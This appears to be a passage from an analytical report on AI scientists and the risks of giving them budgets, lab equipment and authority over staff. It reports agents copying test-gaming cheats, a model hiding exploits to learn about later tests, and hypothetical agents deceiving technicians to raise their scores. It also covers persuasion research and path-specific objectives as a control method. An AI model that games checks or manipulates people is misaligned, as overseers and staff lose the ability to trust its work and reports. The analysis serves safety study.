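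New software could make such laboratories much more common. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, reported on 27 August that Anthropic had released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to operate physical devices. According to Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, each device gets a driver that accepts simple commands, such as "read" a temperature or "write" a new one. The driver also produces a file listing, for the agent, what the device can do and which safety limits the driver will enforce. Connecting a laboratory's devices normally takes weeks or months, and Anthropic says the standard reduces this to hours or minutes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used it to run a standard dose-response experiment about three times as fast as before.

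In the payback model, faster set-up lowers k, the time it takes to gain new capacity. An agent would still have to obtain a device, but connecting it would no longer be much of an obstacle. The standard could also help managers limit an agent, for example by giving it read-only access to the instrument that determines its score.

Some of the agent's work can run without the agent. In Anthropic's tests, Claude learned to align a laser by adjusting it and watching the beam through a camera. It then wrote a script that did the whole alignment with a single command. Scripts like this are faster and more predictable than an agent that reasons about every step. But managers who want to stop an experiment would need to stop the scripts as well as the agent.

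*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that an open-ended AI scientist must be able to invent a new measurement when the existing ones are inadequate. Managers can't calibrate a new instrument before it exists, but they could refuse to count its readings until someone has shown from established theory what it measures, as in Kuhn's example of the instrument for measuring the wavelength of light.

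### How often people still step in

Figures on repairs by people are scarce. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack, a spill or a missing ingredient stops the work, and the robots can't always restart it themselves. A graduate student then gets an alert, sometimes in the middle of the night, and tries to fix the problem remotely using the laboratory's cameras. Sisson reports that the laboratory works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher but doesn't report how often these interruptions happen.

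The most precise figure comes from the quantum computing company QuEra, which used Anthropic's standard to keep lasers at an exact frequency. The agent wrote a controller that restored the frequency without help 99.3 per cent of the time, so a person would have to step in about once in every 140 failures. This rate covers only one type of fault in one laser system. Researchers at the drug company Genentech had more trouble with a routine protein test. Claude mistook errors caused by foam in the samples for software bugs, and people had to explain that the problem was physical.

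Ginkgo's staffing gives a rougher idea of how much help an automated laboratory needs. Smith and colleagues credit eight people with preparing and loading materials and doing the manual experiments, and another six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that language models can automate parts of the research cycle with a particular set of equipment, but that existing studies do not show a system working unattended as a general scientist. It also notes that the laboratories best connected to agents can be mechanically limited, while more dexterous robots can be hard to connect.

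Needing human help limits what an agent could gain by taking over a laboratory, since the robots might stop the first time a rack jams. It also makes the people who do the repairs valuable to the agent. If two groups' racks jammed on the same night, an agent that wrote the alerts could make its own group's problem sound more urgent.

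## Does coordinating people give an AI reasons to influence them?

An AI agent that coordinates people has a reason to influence them whenever its score depends on what they do. If a technician decides how soon to fix a jammed rack, and the repair determines how much data the agent gets, the agent can raise its score by changing the technician's mind. In the electrolyte programme, the same goes for staff who build cells, collaborators in other groups and reviewers who check the findings. A path runs through each of them from the agent's decision to its score:

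- work order → technician's beliefs and effort → usable cells → score
- request → collaborator's willingness to help → extra data → score
- write-up → reviewer's opinion → accepted findings → score

The managers can't cut these paths, as they could with the budget, because the agent couldn't direct any work if its work orders had no effect on the technician. They want the agent to influence people in some ways but not in others.

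### Direction and manipulation

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Suppose the agent wants a technician to rebuild three cells. It could explain that two of the last three short-circuited. The technician can check this in the log, and might reply that the real fault was a bad batch of parts. Or the agent could falsely claim that the mixture is about to break a record, and the technician may then work harder only because they believe it.

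The score depends only on the number of usable cells, so a lie that yields more cells scores higher than the truth. The causal influence diagram doesn't distinguish a lie from a true message either, because both affect the score through the technician's beliefs and effort.

Asking staff what they think of the agent might not reveal the difference. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise or lower belief, and people rated those promoting the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's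 sense that the persuader had lied.

A rule about the messages themselves may work better. When Costello and colleagues told the model to provide only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

Such a rule might hinder the agent little when the facts support its request. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined why conversations with AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories. A model that only supplied facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by about 12 points, which was not detectably different from the effect of a model told to persuade. The effect was much weaker when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. An agent with a good case for rebuilding three cells therefore has little to gain by lying. It has more to gain when its case is weak, for example when it wants a technician to work late on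 a mixture that probably won't succeed.

### How people differ from equipment

A cell-building robot can only build cells, but a technician may also know the scheduler's password, have a key to the next laboratory and be on good terms with the person who orders parts. Influence over one person can therefore give an AI many kinds of power.

People can also grant an agent access to resources, which makes the access look legitimate. If the agent books another group's test channels under a false label, a manager who checks the bookings can find the fraud. But if the group lends the agent ten channels because it told them a false story, every booking is genuine, and the manager would have to read the conversation to discover the deception.

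A short planning horizon gives little protection against persuasion, because a request to a colleague may take only a few minutes. But people can refuse, complain to managers and remember that the agent deceived them, so a failed attempt to persuade someone has worse consequences for the agent than a failed attempt to use a machine.

Some of these people also judge the agent's work, so influencing them can help the agent in two ways. In the electrolyte programme, for example, the same technician could build the cells and retest the best mixtures. If the agent had talked up a mixture to get the technician to put more effort into it, the technician might also interpret an ambiguous result more favourably. The managers could prevent this by giving the retest to someone who doesn't know which mixtures the agent favours.

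### Scoring an agent as if it had no influence

Designers could also change how they calculate the score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes scoring an agent as if chosen causal paths were absent, so that it gets no reward through them. The method is meant for what the paper calls "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Designers would not want to specify which beliefs a recommendation system should produce, but they can try to remove its incentive to change them.

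The method compares what the agent does with a default action. An ordinary agent chooses the action a that maximises

U(a, Z_a)

where U is the score and Z_a is the value that the delicate variable takes after action a. An agent with a path-specific objective maximises

U(a, Z_ā)

where ā is the default action. The calculation lets a affect everything except the delicate variable, which keeps the value it would have had under the default. No choice of a can change Z_ā, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over it.

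In Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, so an ordinary agent pushes them into a river. The researchers then made the person's position the delicate variable and scored the agent as if the person were still on the path. The agent now gains nothing by pushing, so it goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to changes that have already happened.

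In an example with invented numbers, the electrolyte agent could face a similar choice when it writes a work order. A careful order gives detailed handling instructions and describes the mixture accurately. An exciting order leaves out some instructions and claims that the mixture is close to a breakthrough. After reading the exciting order, the technician stays late to build more cells, but more of them fail. The managers treat the technician's belief about the mixture as delicate. Their default is the programme's standard work order, which would lead the technician to build 40 cells.

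| | Careful order | Exciting order |
|---|---|---|
| Cells the technician builds | 40 | 50 |
| Share that work | 90% | 80% |
| Ordinary score (working cells) | 36 | 40 |
| Path-specific score, assuming 40 cells | 36 | 32 |

The exciting order gets a higher ordinary score, but the careful one gets a higher path-specific score, because the path-specific score excludes the ten extra cells and still rewards good instructions.

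This works only if the managers know how the technician's belief affects the results. Suppose excitement also makes the technician more careful, so that 92 per cent of the cells work. If the managers missed this effect and held only the number of cells fixed, the exciting order would score 36.8 and the agent would prefer it again. The managers would also have to include any effect on other people, for example if the technician passes the exciting story on to a reviewer.

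The managers would also need to know how many cells the technician would have built after the standard order, which nobody observes when the agent sends a different one. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that experiments alone can't determine this for effects that unfold over more than one step. They suggest approximating it by simulating what would happen under a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate variable usually changes, or holding that variable at its present value. Whichever method the managers choose, the estimate mustn't depend on the order they are scoring. If they estimated the technician's normal output from that same week's records, the exciting order would raise the estimate and still earn the agent credit.

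Another drawback is that the method removes the reward for honest influence too. If the mixture is promising, a truthful explanation might also persuade the technician to build 50 cells, but the agent would gain nothing by giving one. The managers could have a person write an accurate explanation and use that as the default. They would then score the agent as if the technician had put in the effort that explanation would prompt, whatever the agent wrote.

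The method also doesn't prevent influence as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested it on a simulated recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. All three approximations slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to influence people makes an agent safe only if its unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. In a laboratory, technicians who often see the agent's plans succeed may stop questioning them, even if the agent has no incentive to make that happen.

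### How persuasive are current models?

Current models can be more persuasive than experts in short text conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, mostly about British policy. Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This didn't significantly improve their results.

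The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. This suggests that laboratories could weaken an agent's influence by limiting the length of its messages to staff, with an exception for long technical instructions.

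The most relevant experiment for an agent that wants equipment is one in which people could give something away. Participants chatted with an AI or a professional fundraiser for about ten minutes, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. Giving part of a small bonus to a well-known charity is much easier than lending a stranger laboratory equipment, so this is only weak evidence of how often a collaborator would agree to lend it.

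When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. An agent that needed months of extra effort from a technician would have to keep persuading them, whereas an agent that needed a password would only have to persuade someone until they handed it over.

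Persuasion also seems to be much weaker when a chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. It moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation.

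That protection is weaker in a laboratory. Chatbot users can change the subject, but technicians have to read their work orders, and the agent's requests concern the work itself. Staff can also check many of its claims against results, which voters can rarely do. The eight-week experiment is therefore reassuring about an agent that occasionally hints at what it wants, but less so about one that argues for it every morning. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects seen in studies haven't yet appeared in the real world. Few laboratories have given an agent this much contact with staff, so their experience can't yet show whether such effects would occur there.

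Staff might also argue with an AI less than they would with a human manager. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more easily persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. If laboratory technicians react the same way, they might not raise objections that would have prevented a bad experiment.

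Telling people what the agent is trying to achieve may reduce its influence on them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and showed its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues tested, by at least 2 points on each, whereas a simple label did little. In *Just the Facts*, however, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them had no detectable effect. That study concerned conspiracy theories rather than policy, so it isn't clear whether showing the instructions made the difference. A laboratory could easily take the same approach by showing staff how it scores the agent.

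Managers who want to detect influence should look at what people do as well as what they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the conversations that most increased support for a petition were not generally the ones that produced the most signatures. An agent scored on cells could therefore learn to write messages that get technicians to stay late without changing their opinion of the mixture, and a survey of their opinions would not detect this.

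### AI systems that direct researchers

There is little direct evidence about how an AI in charge of researchers would treat them. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (2026) reviewed existing AI scientists and found that most give people supervisory roles, such as defining the problem, checking results and approving work.

In a few systems, people carry out experiments that an AI has proposed. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes Robin, which looks for possible new drugs. Robin generates hypotheses, human researchers test them in the laboratory, and Robin uses the results to refine its hypotheses. Google's Co-Scientist proposed leukaemia treatments that people tested on cells, but according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), expert scientists guided that work and decided which experiments to do first. An AI that suggests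 experiments to scientists who set the priorities has less opportunity to influence them than one that assigns their work.

An AI has also organised people as research subjects. With minimal human oversight, the system in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) designed and ran an online psychology experiment with 288 participants, analysed the data and wrote the paper. Such a system has a reason to keep participants from dropping out, but they can leave by closing the browser, and they don't control its equipment or review its paper.

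Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) summarises a *Time* report on the clearest case of an AI managing employees, in which the company Andon Labs put Anthropic's Claude in charge of staff at a San Francisco store. Claude fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had been slow to act because the employee handbook had dropped out of its working memory. An AI can therefore have real authority over someone's job, and staff who know it can fire them may find its requests hard to refuse.

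### Would coordinating AI agents avoid the problem?

Laboratories could avoid some of these problems by having the agent coordinate other AI agents. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a physics laboratory in which different models acted as principal investigator, manager, experimentalist and computational researcher. People built the apparatus and set limits on voltage and power. An AI experimentalist has no physical access to the building and no personal contacts in purchasing. Laboratory managers can read every message it receives and decide what it can access, so a coordinating agent may gain less by influencing it than by influencing a person.

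But if the other agents build the cells or analyse the readings, the coordinating agent can still raise its score by changing what they do, and they turn out to be easy to influence. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass that test, and to report a task they couldn't complete properly. Across 17 experiments, Vaid counted 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

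When Luna agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Telling lone agents, who had no example to copy, that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat.

Catching a cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from cheating. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68 per cent of agents still copied it, down from 96 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. One likely reason is that agents learned from the record how to pass a test that every honest solution failed.

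Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

None of this required an agent that wanted to influence its teammates. Encouragement made no difference. When the cheating agent posted a message recommending its approach, 53 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. An agent scored on how many of its team's results pass a check could therefore benefit just by leaving an accepted cheat where the others will see it. In the electrolyte programme, for example, an analysis agent might discard inconvenient readings to meet the repeatability standard. If the software accepted its work, other agents could learn to do the same.

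Warnings were more effective before a cheat had been marked as accepted. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team first.

The results may not apply to every model or kind of work. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that every model from one company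 will resist copying cheats.

Bad habits are at least easier to remove from agents than from people, because managers can start every task with a fresh agent but can't make technicians forget cheating they have seen accepted. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

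## Which of these features does transformative normal science need?

AI systems have done their best science so far with very little of the four features. In the leading cases, people chose the problem, paid for the computing and did most of the physical work. But few of these results are transformative, and somebody has to supply all four features in the programmes that turn a result into a medicine or a battery.

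The table compares six cases. "No" means that no such role for the AI appears in published accounts. Those accounts don't include how far into the future each system's objective counted results, so the second column gives the length of the work instead.

| Case | Length of the AI's work | Controlled money or equipment? | Acted on the physical world? | Directed people? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
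| AlphaFold, 2020 | One protein at a time | No | No | No | Measured the structures it learned from |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo, February 2026 | Six rounds over six months | Chose recipes within a fixed template | Through robots that staff programmed | No | Set the goal, bought and prepared materials |
| HAWK attack, July 2026 | About 60 hours | Used about $100,000 of computing | No | No | Chose the target, advised on organisation |
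| Enzyme search, September 2026 | 21 hours | No | No | No | Disputed |
| OpenAI's manuscripts, October 2026 | About three hours per result | No | No | No | Chose about 4,000 problems, usually wrote one prompt for each |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | About six weeks, in stages | No | No | No | Chose the problem and guided the approach |

AlphaFold, the oldest of these systems, had the four features to the smallest degree and has probably had the largest effect. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, which largely determine what the proteins do. Finding one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them, and by 2022 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize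 in Chemistry.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence. It makes no plans, and its prediction for one protein doesn't affect which protein it is given next. It could work this way because experimentalists had already spent about 50 years measuring the roughly 170,000 structures that DeepMind used to train it.

### How much did people guide the work?

The systems of 2026 are far more general, but OpenAI used one of them in much the same way. On 6 October the company released 722 papers by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI considers 63 per cent of the 372 fully solved and another 27 per cent solved in special cases. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds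 more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000.

A model with one theorem to prove doesn't need to impress a funder or persuade staff, but it could still benefit from more computing. One of the biggest results in the release was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used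 far more than three hours of computing. If they are right, more computing leads to better theorems, and a model that cared about its theorems would have a reason to want more.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. This is the conjecture that Minsky's imaginary system consumed the Earth to prove. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. He had been combining two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the search towards a similar setting that applied to the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", with dozens of steps that astonished him. His timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the proof on 16 November.

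According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis seems to have required its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises the magazine's comparison, in which Alpöge worked repeatedly with Claude for months while OpenAI used single prompts. In this case a person decided which half-promising idea deserved the next month, which is the part of mathematics most like managing a research programme.

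Perhaps a person didn't have to. In August Anthropic described an earlier result about the same function, in which Claude raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. The researcher mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going" or "believe in yourself", which seems to have helped Claude get past its initial doubt that it could make progress.

Encouragement also mattered in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Claude at first refused to engage because it considered any improvement impossible. After a researcher told it that models tend not to try, it rewrote its set-up to look for new ideas. Over the next three days it received only three substantive messages: an instruction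 to stop looking for simple attacks, a rejection of its proposal to switch ciphers, and a reminder that the researchers wanted hard findings. Claude then found the main idea for an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

An agent with a long planning horizon might have persisted without being told to, because it would have had more to gain from eventual success. Here a person wrote a few sentences telling the agent to continue. The same messages kept the target fixed, which is another decision managers make.

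The researcher on the HAWK attack worked more closely with Claude but gave it little technical direction. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years, and a group of Claude agents found a serious weakness in about 60 hours. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Most of the researcher's advice was about how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The agents also did a little of the management themselves. The first agent to consider the crucial idea dismissed it as infeasible, but another made it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed.

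It is much harder to tell who managed the enzyme search. In September Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. If every agent ran throughout, they did about 20,000 hours of work, roughly ten years for one full-time researcher. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team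 could not read them.

The dispute matters because the hard part of searching an enormous database is often knowing what to look for. If people told the agents what to look for, the agents worked as very fast research assistants. If the agents worked it out themselves, this would be a good example of AI systems choosing a question in biology. Either way, the agents needed databases and computing but not control over a laboratory.

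### Which results are transformative?

AlphaFold has the best claim to being transformative, because biologists routinely use its predictions, which have changed how people study proteins. The others are excellent results whose wider effects are small or unknown. GPT-5's recipes made one laboratory process cheaper. As of early October, nobody knew what the new enzyme system did.

The mathematics has had no practical effect yet. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. Leech and colleagues think the same of the step towards the Riemann hypothesis. It removes chance from some algorithms, but the versions that use it are already fast. Aaronson still has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find practical uses for some of them.

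That understanding may take a long time. Torres reports that written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026) has been writing a readable guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of several AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright. Aaronson points out that people could also leave understanding and applying such results to AI, though he would rather keep human understanding at the centre.

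Cryptography could be an exception. Neither of Anthropic's attacks affects any system in use, but an equally large improvement in attacks on a widely used cipher could. Companies and governments would have to replace the cipher quickly, and until they did, anyone who knew the attack could read private messages. Finding the attack would take a puzzle to work on, some computers and perhaps a week. Anthropic suggests that researchers decide in advance how to respond if a model makes such a discovery. Of the four features, a transformative result of this kind would need only a supply of computing.

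AI research could be another exception. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. Improving an AI system doesn't require a chemistry laboratory, and many improvements are easy to measure. But large training runs are expensive, so somebody has to decide which ideas get computing power. OpenAI says its staff still make these decisions.

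In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) doubts that the October release shows anything about other fields. He thinks the model could be a real step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of automatic proof-checking that works only in mathematics. The attack on the HAWK signature scheme suggests that the ability extends at least a little beyond mathematics, but such attacks are also easy to test.

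### Cheap checks and slow tests

Mathematics has an advantage over most other sciences because a computer can check a proof that nobody understands. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. Quanta reports that experts could not make sense of the outline he published with it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers still certified the proof within about a day. They confirmed that it proved the right statement, dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs checked the logic. Rubinstein separately compiled all 175,187 files and found no errors.

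Checking is much slower when people have to do it. Claude took about a week to find the attack on AES, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If each of OpenAI's 372 results took that much effort, checking them all would take about 60 researcher-years. Specialists would probably be quicker, since the two researchers had to learn much of the cryptography first. The attack on HAWK was easier to check because Anthropic could run it, and 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean.

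*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains that an AI system can search by generating a vast number of candidates and keeping the ones that pass a check, if each check takes almost no time or money. But in biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

The electrolyte programme has the same problem. OpenAI's model could try 4,000 problems and fail on more than 3,600 of them without doing much harm. If the electrolyte agent proposed 4,000 mixtures and the managers wanted three cells of each, the robot would need 50 months to build and test them. The programme therefore has to ration its tests, so choosing them well matters much more. It also needs people to keep the equipment running and enough money to last until the results arrive. In medicine, many of the tests involve patients, so the results also depend on volunteers, doctors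 and regulators.

Slow tests are therefore a reason to expect transformative science outside mathematics and computing to need all four features, but the AI system doesn't have to have all of them itself.

### What a drug programme needs and what its AI needs

Turning CRISPR gene editing into a medicine required people to plan years ahead, control large budgets and coordinate hundreds of people, none of which the original discovery needed. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed that they could direct the enzyme Cas9 to cut DNA at a place of their choosing. Over the next eleven years, companies raised money, developed ways to manufacture a treatment, recruited patients and followed them to see whether it worked. British regulators approved the first medicine based on the technique, for two inherited blood disorders, in November 2023.

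An AI system that proposes drug molecules could be in a similar position. Suppose a company gives it the structure of a protein that a drug should block and the results of earlier tests. The system proposes 50 molecules and explains its choices. Chemists make the molecules, other staff test them on cells, and the company decides whether to take any of them to a clinical trial. The trial may last for years, but the system doesn't have to run it or still exist when it ends.

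The system does have to think about the trial. A molecule that works on cells might damage the liver after six months of treatment, and a system that ignored this would waste researchers' time. Zitnik writes that AI scientists will have to reason over horizons of days to months. But a system can reason about a distant result without having an objective that depends on it, just as a structural engineer can work out how a bridge will age without having a personal stake in its condition in 50 years.

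Learning from slow tests is more difficult. Zitnik notes that these systems need to learn from feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy. As in the electrolyte programme, rewarding the system for a later success would give it a reason to influence the outcome, for example through the choice of patients. The company could instead train a separate model on records of old trials to predict liver damage, and use its prediction to score each molecule as soon as the system proposes it. The molecule-proposing system would then gain nothing from influencing later trials, provided its objective really ended with the score.

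The system might learn to exploit errors in the prediction by proposing molecules that only look safe. This would be a serious failure, but it wouldn't give the system more money, equipment or influence, and later tests could expose it. The approach also depends on enough old trials to learn from. For an entirely new type of drug there may be none, and the company would have to rely more on expert judgement.

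Even with fast feedback, somebody has to decide which experiments to run. In the arrangement Zitnik describes, scientists choose the experiments, while the AI continuously compares its hypotheses with the accumulating results and records which hypothesis led to which result. The AI would need access to the data for this, but not authority over the laboratory.

### Does deep science require an agent that plans?

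This division of labour between scientists and AI might fail if the ability to make discoveries comes with the motives of a manager. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated a closely related question with Yudkowsky in late 2021. Ngo wanted to know why Yudkowsky thought an AI system able to invent nanotechnology would almost inevitably be dangerous.

Ngo described two possible accounts of scientific discovery. In one, discovery takes deliberate effort, and a scientist has to pursue a goal when choosing and testing hypotheses. In the other, discovery depends on flashes of insight, which come from a kind of pattern-matching that has little to do with the insights' real-world consequences. If the insight account is right, an AI system might produce scientific ideas without planning, much as AlphaFold produces protein structures.

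Ngo thought the effort account probably described human scientists better, but he wasn't sure how much this was because evolution had never optimised people for science. For activities it had optimised them for, such as sport, he compared the process to a coach and a player. The coach decides what to practise, but the player relies almost entirely on trained intuitions. He also expected people to find increasingly clever ways to combine narrow systems. For example, they might train one system to help supply simulated data that another lacked.

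Yudkowsky replied that the insight account was false. Flashes of insight come to people who "were looking in nonrandom places", and earlier successes and failures had trained any intuition they relied on. To invent nanotechnology, he thought, a system would have to work out which questions to ask, plan how to answer them, find new ways to represent them and discard generalisations that had worked before. AlphaFold could do none of this. It lacked the necessary concepts and any means of inventing or using them.

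He didn't think that combining narrow systems would help much either. If real tests are expensive and simulation is impossible, there isn't enough data to train a system for the task, or to train a second system to generate the missing data. He also asked why a system powerful enough to do all this would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or to notice itself. He couldn't rule out a system that did good science by thinking thousands of shallow thoughts a minute, but he considered it unlikely.

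The theorems of 2026 don't settle this argument, because both men expected AI to succeed at mathematics first. Ngo predicted that AI could do mathematics with fairly shallow thinking, as it had played Go, and Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science. Outsiders also know little about how OpenAI's model found its proofs. Leech and colleagues note that the company published its prompts for only ten of them, along with short summaries of the model's attempts.

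The attack on HAWK is more informative. The agents reviewed the literature, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and returned to an idea that one of them had rejected. This looks much more like deliberate effort than disconnected insights, so it counts in favour of Yudkowsky's account of discovery. But the agents' plans were about lattices, the mathematical structures on which HAWK relies. Someone else had set the problem, and the agents could choose questions within it and plan how to answer them without planning how to win next year's funding. So even if deep science requires planning, the planner may not have to manage the programme.

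Yudkowsky's question about noticing humans is still a good one, because a model that can plan a 60-hour attack on a signature scheme can presumably also plan around the people who evaluate it. GPT-5.6 Sol did something like this when it hid exploits in its early submissions to learn about later tests. Keeping management away from an AI scientist therefore depends on what the system can reach and what its objective rewards, since we can't rely on it being unable to think about managers.

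The choice of questions is another gap in the evidence. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) divide mathematical research into choosing questions, developing theories to approach them, and finding and proving the answers. In February they published ten questions from their own unpublished work to test only the last of these abilities. The best public systems struggled with many of them when given one attempt. AI has improved greatly since then, but mostly on questions that people had already chosen, including one from 1859.

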